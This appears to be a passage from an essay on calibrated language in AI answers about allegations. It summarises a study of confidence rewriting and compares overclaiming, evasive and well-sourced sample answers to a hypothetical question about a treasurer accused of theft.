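Yeh and colleagues tested the system on five open-weight models and three sets of questions. When it used agreement among sampled answers, calibration error in the rewritten text fell by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. When the correction came from a different set of questions, the error still fell by 30% to 62%. The system also did better than asking models to hedge. Its drawbacks are that it has to sample 20 answers and that it relies on three language models to stand in for human readers, though the researchers checked these against human ratings.

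They also report gains in "faithfulness", but they mean something different from what Eikema and colleagues measured. Their score is better when the correct answer would surprise readers less. It penalises a wrong answer more heavily if readers agree on how confident it sounds, so vague wording can reduce the penalty for a mistake, whereas a town council needs wording that everyone reads the same way.

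Using this system for allegations runs into the same problem as testing calibration, which is a lack of known answers. Neither method adds information about sources, so a user given even a perfectly chosen "likely" would not learn that the investigator had read the bank records and the news site had not.

### Three answers to the treasurer question

Suppose a user asks "Did the treasurer steal the money?" after the audit has come out, and the model has all the documents. An overclaiming answer might be:

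> Yes. An investigation found that the treasurer stole $40,000 through eleven fake payments, and an audit confirmed it.

By using the word "found", the answer presents the investigator's judgement of likelihood as an official finding. Missing invoices do not show that the payments were fake, and the audit neither confirmed a theft nor identified who ordered the payments. Every detail in the answer has some connection to a real document, so a user might well believe it.

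An evasive answer might be:

> This is a complex and sensitive matter with many perspectives. There have been allegations, but everyone is innocent until proven guilty, and it would be inappropriate to speculate.

This answer avoids a false accusation, but it leaves out the investigator, the audit and the missing money. It doesn't say who made the allegations or why anyone might doubt them. It also treats the presumption of innocence, which limits punishment, as a reason not to discuss the evidence.

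A sound answer would give the user more to work with:

> Nobody has established that she did. An investigator hired by the town reviewed the bank records and wrote on 20 April that it was "highly likely" she stole the money. A former colleague accused her in March but has not said how he knows, and the local news report only repeats his claim. An audit published on 15 June found that the money left in eleven payments with no invoices, but it did not identify who ordered them. Someone else may have taken the money, or the missing paperwork may have an innocent explanation. I think the chance that she took it is about even or somewhat higher, but this is a rough estimate from limited evidence. Records showing who approved the payments and where the money went could change it a lot.

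Each phrase has a purpose:

| Phrase | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Nobody has established that she did" | Answers the question first and gives the status of the main claim, without saying that she is innocent |
| "On 20 April an investigator hired by the town" | Gives the source, the date and a possible interest in the result |
| "after reviewing the bank records" | Shows what his judgement rests on |
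| "highly likely" | Keeps his own words, because he does not follow an official scale |
| "has not said how he knows" | Explains why the accusation deserves limited weight |
| "only repeats his claim" | Stops the user from counting the news report as a second witness |
| "found that the money left in eleven payments" | States a finding plainly, with no needless "allegedly" |
| "did not identify who ordered them" | Gives the strongest reason to doubt the case against her and names the gap in the evidence |
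| "about even or somewhat higher" | Gives an overall judgement |
| "a rough estimate from limited evidence" | Warns the user that the judgement could easily change |
| "who approved the payments and where the money went" | Identifies the evidence that would change it |

The estimate comes from the earlier calculations, in which the allegation and the letter together supported a probability of 50% to 89%, depending on how much the investigator had relied on the allegation. The letter doesn't show how much, so the estimate stays near 50%. The audit adds little because the investigator had probably seen the same payments. A reader who thought the colleague accused people too readily would go below 50%, which is another reason to call the estimate rough.

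The answer is about 130 words long, which is too long for some users. If a user asks for one sentence, the model could write: "Nobody has established it; an investigator who reviewed the bank records thinks it highly likely, but auditors did not identify who ordered the payments." This drops the colleague and the news site, the two weakest sources, and keeps the main evidence on each side. In the week of the allegation, before the investigator or the auditors had reported, a shorter answer would have been enough: "A former colleague says so, but he hasn't explained how he knows, and I have found nothing that confirms it."
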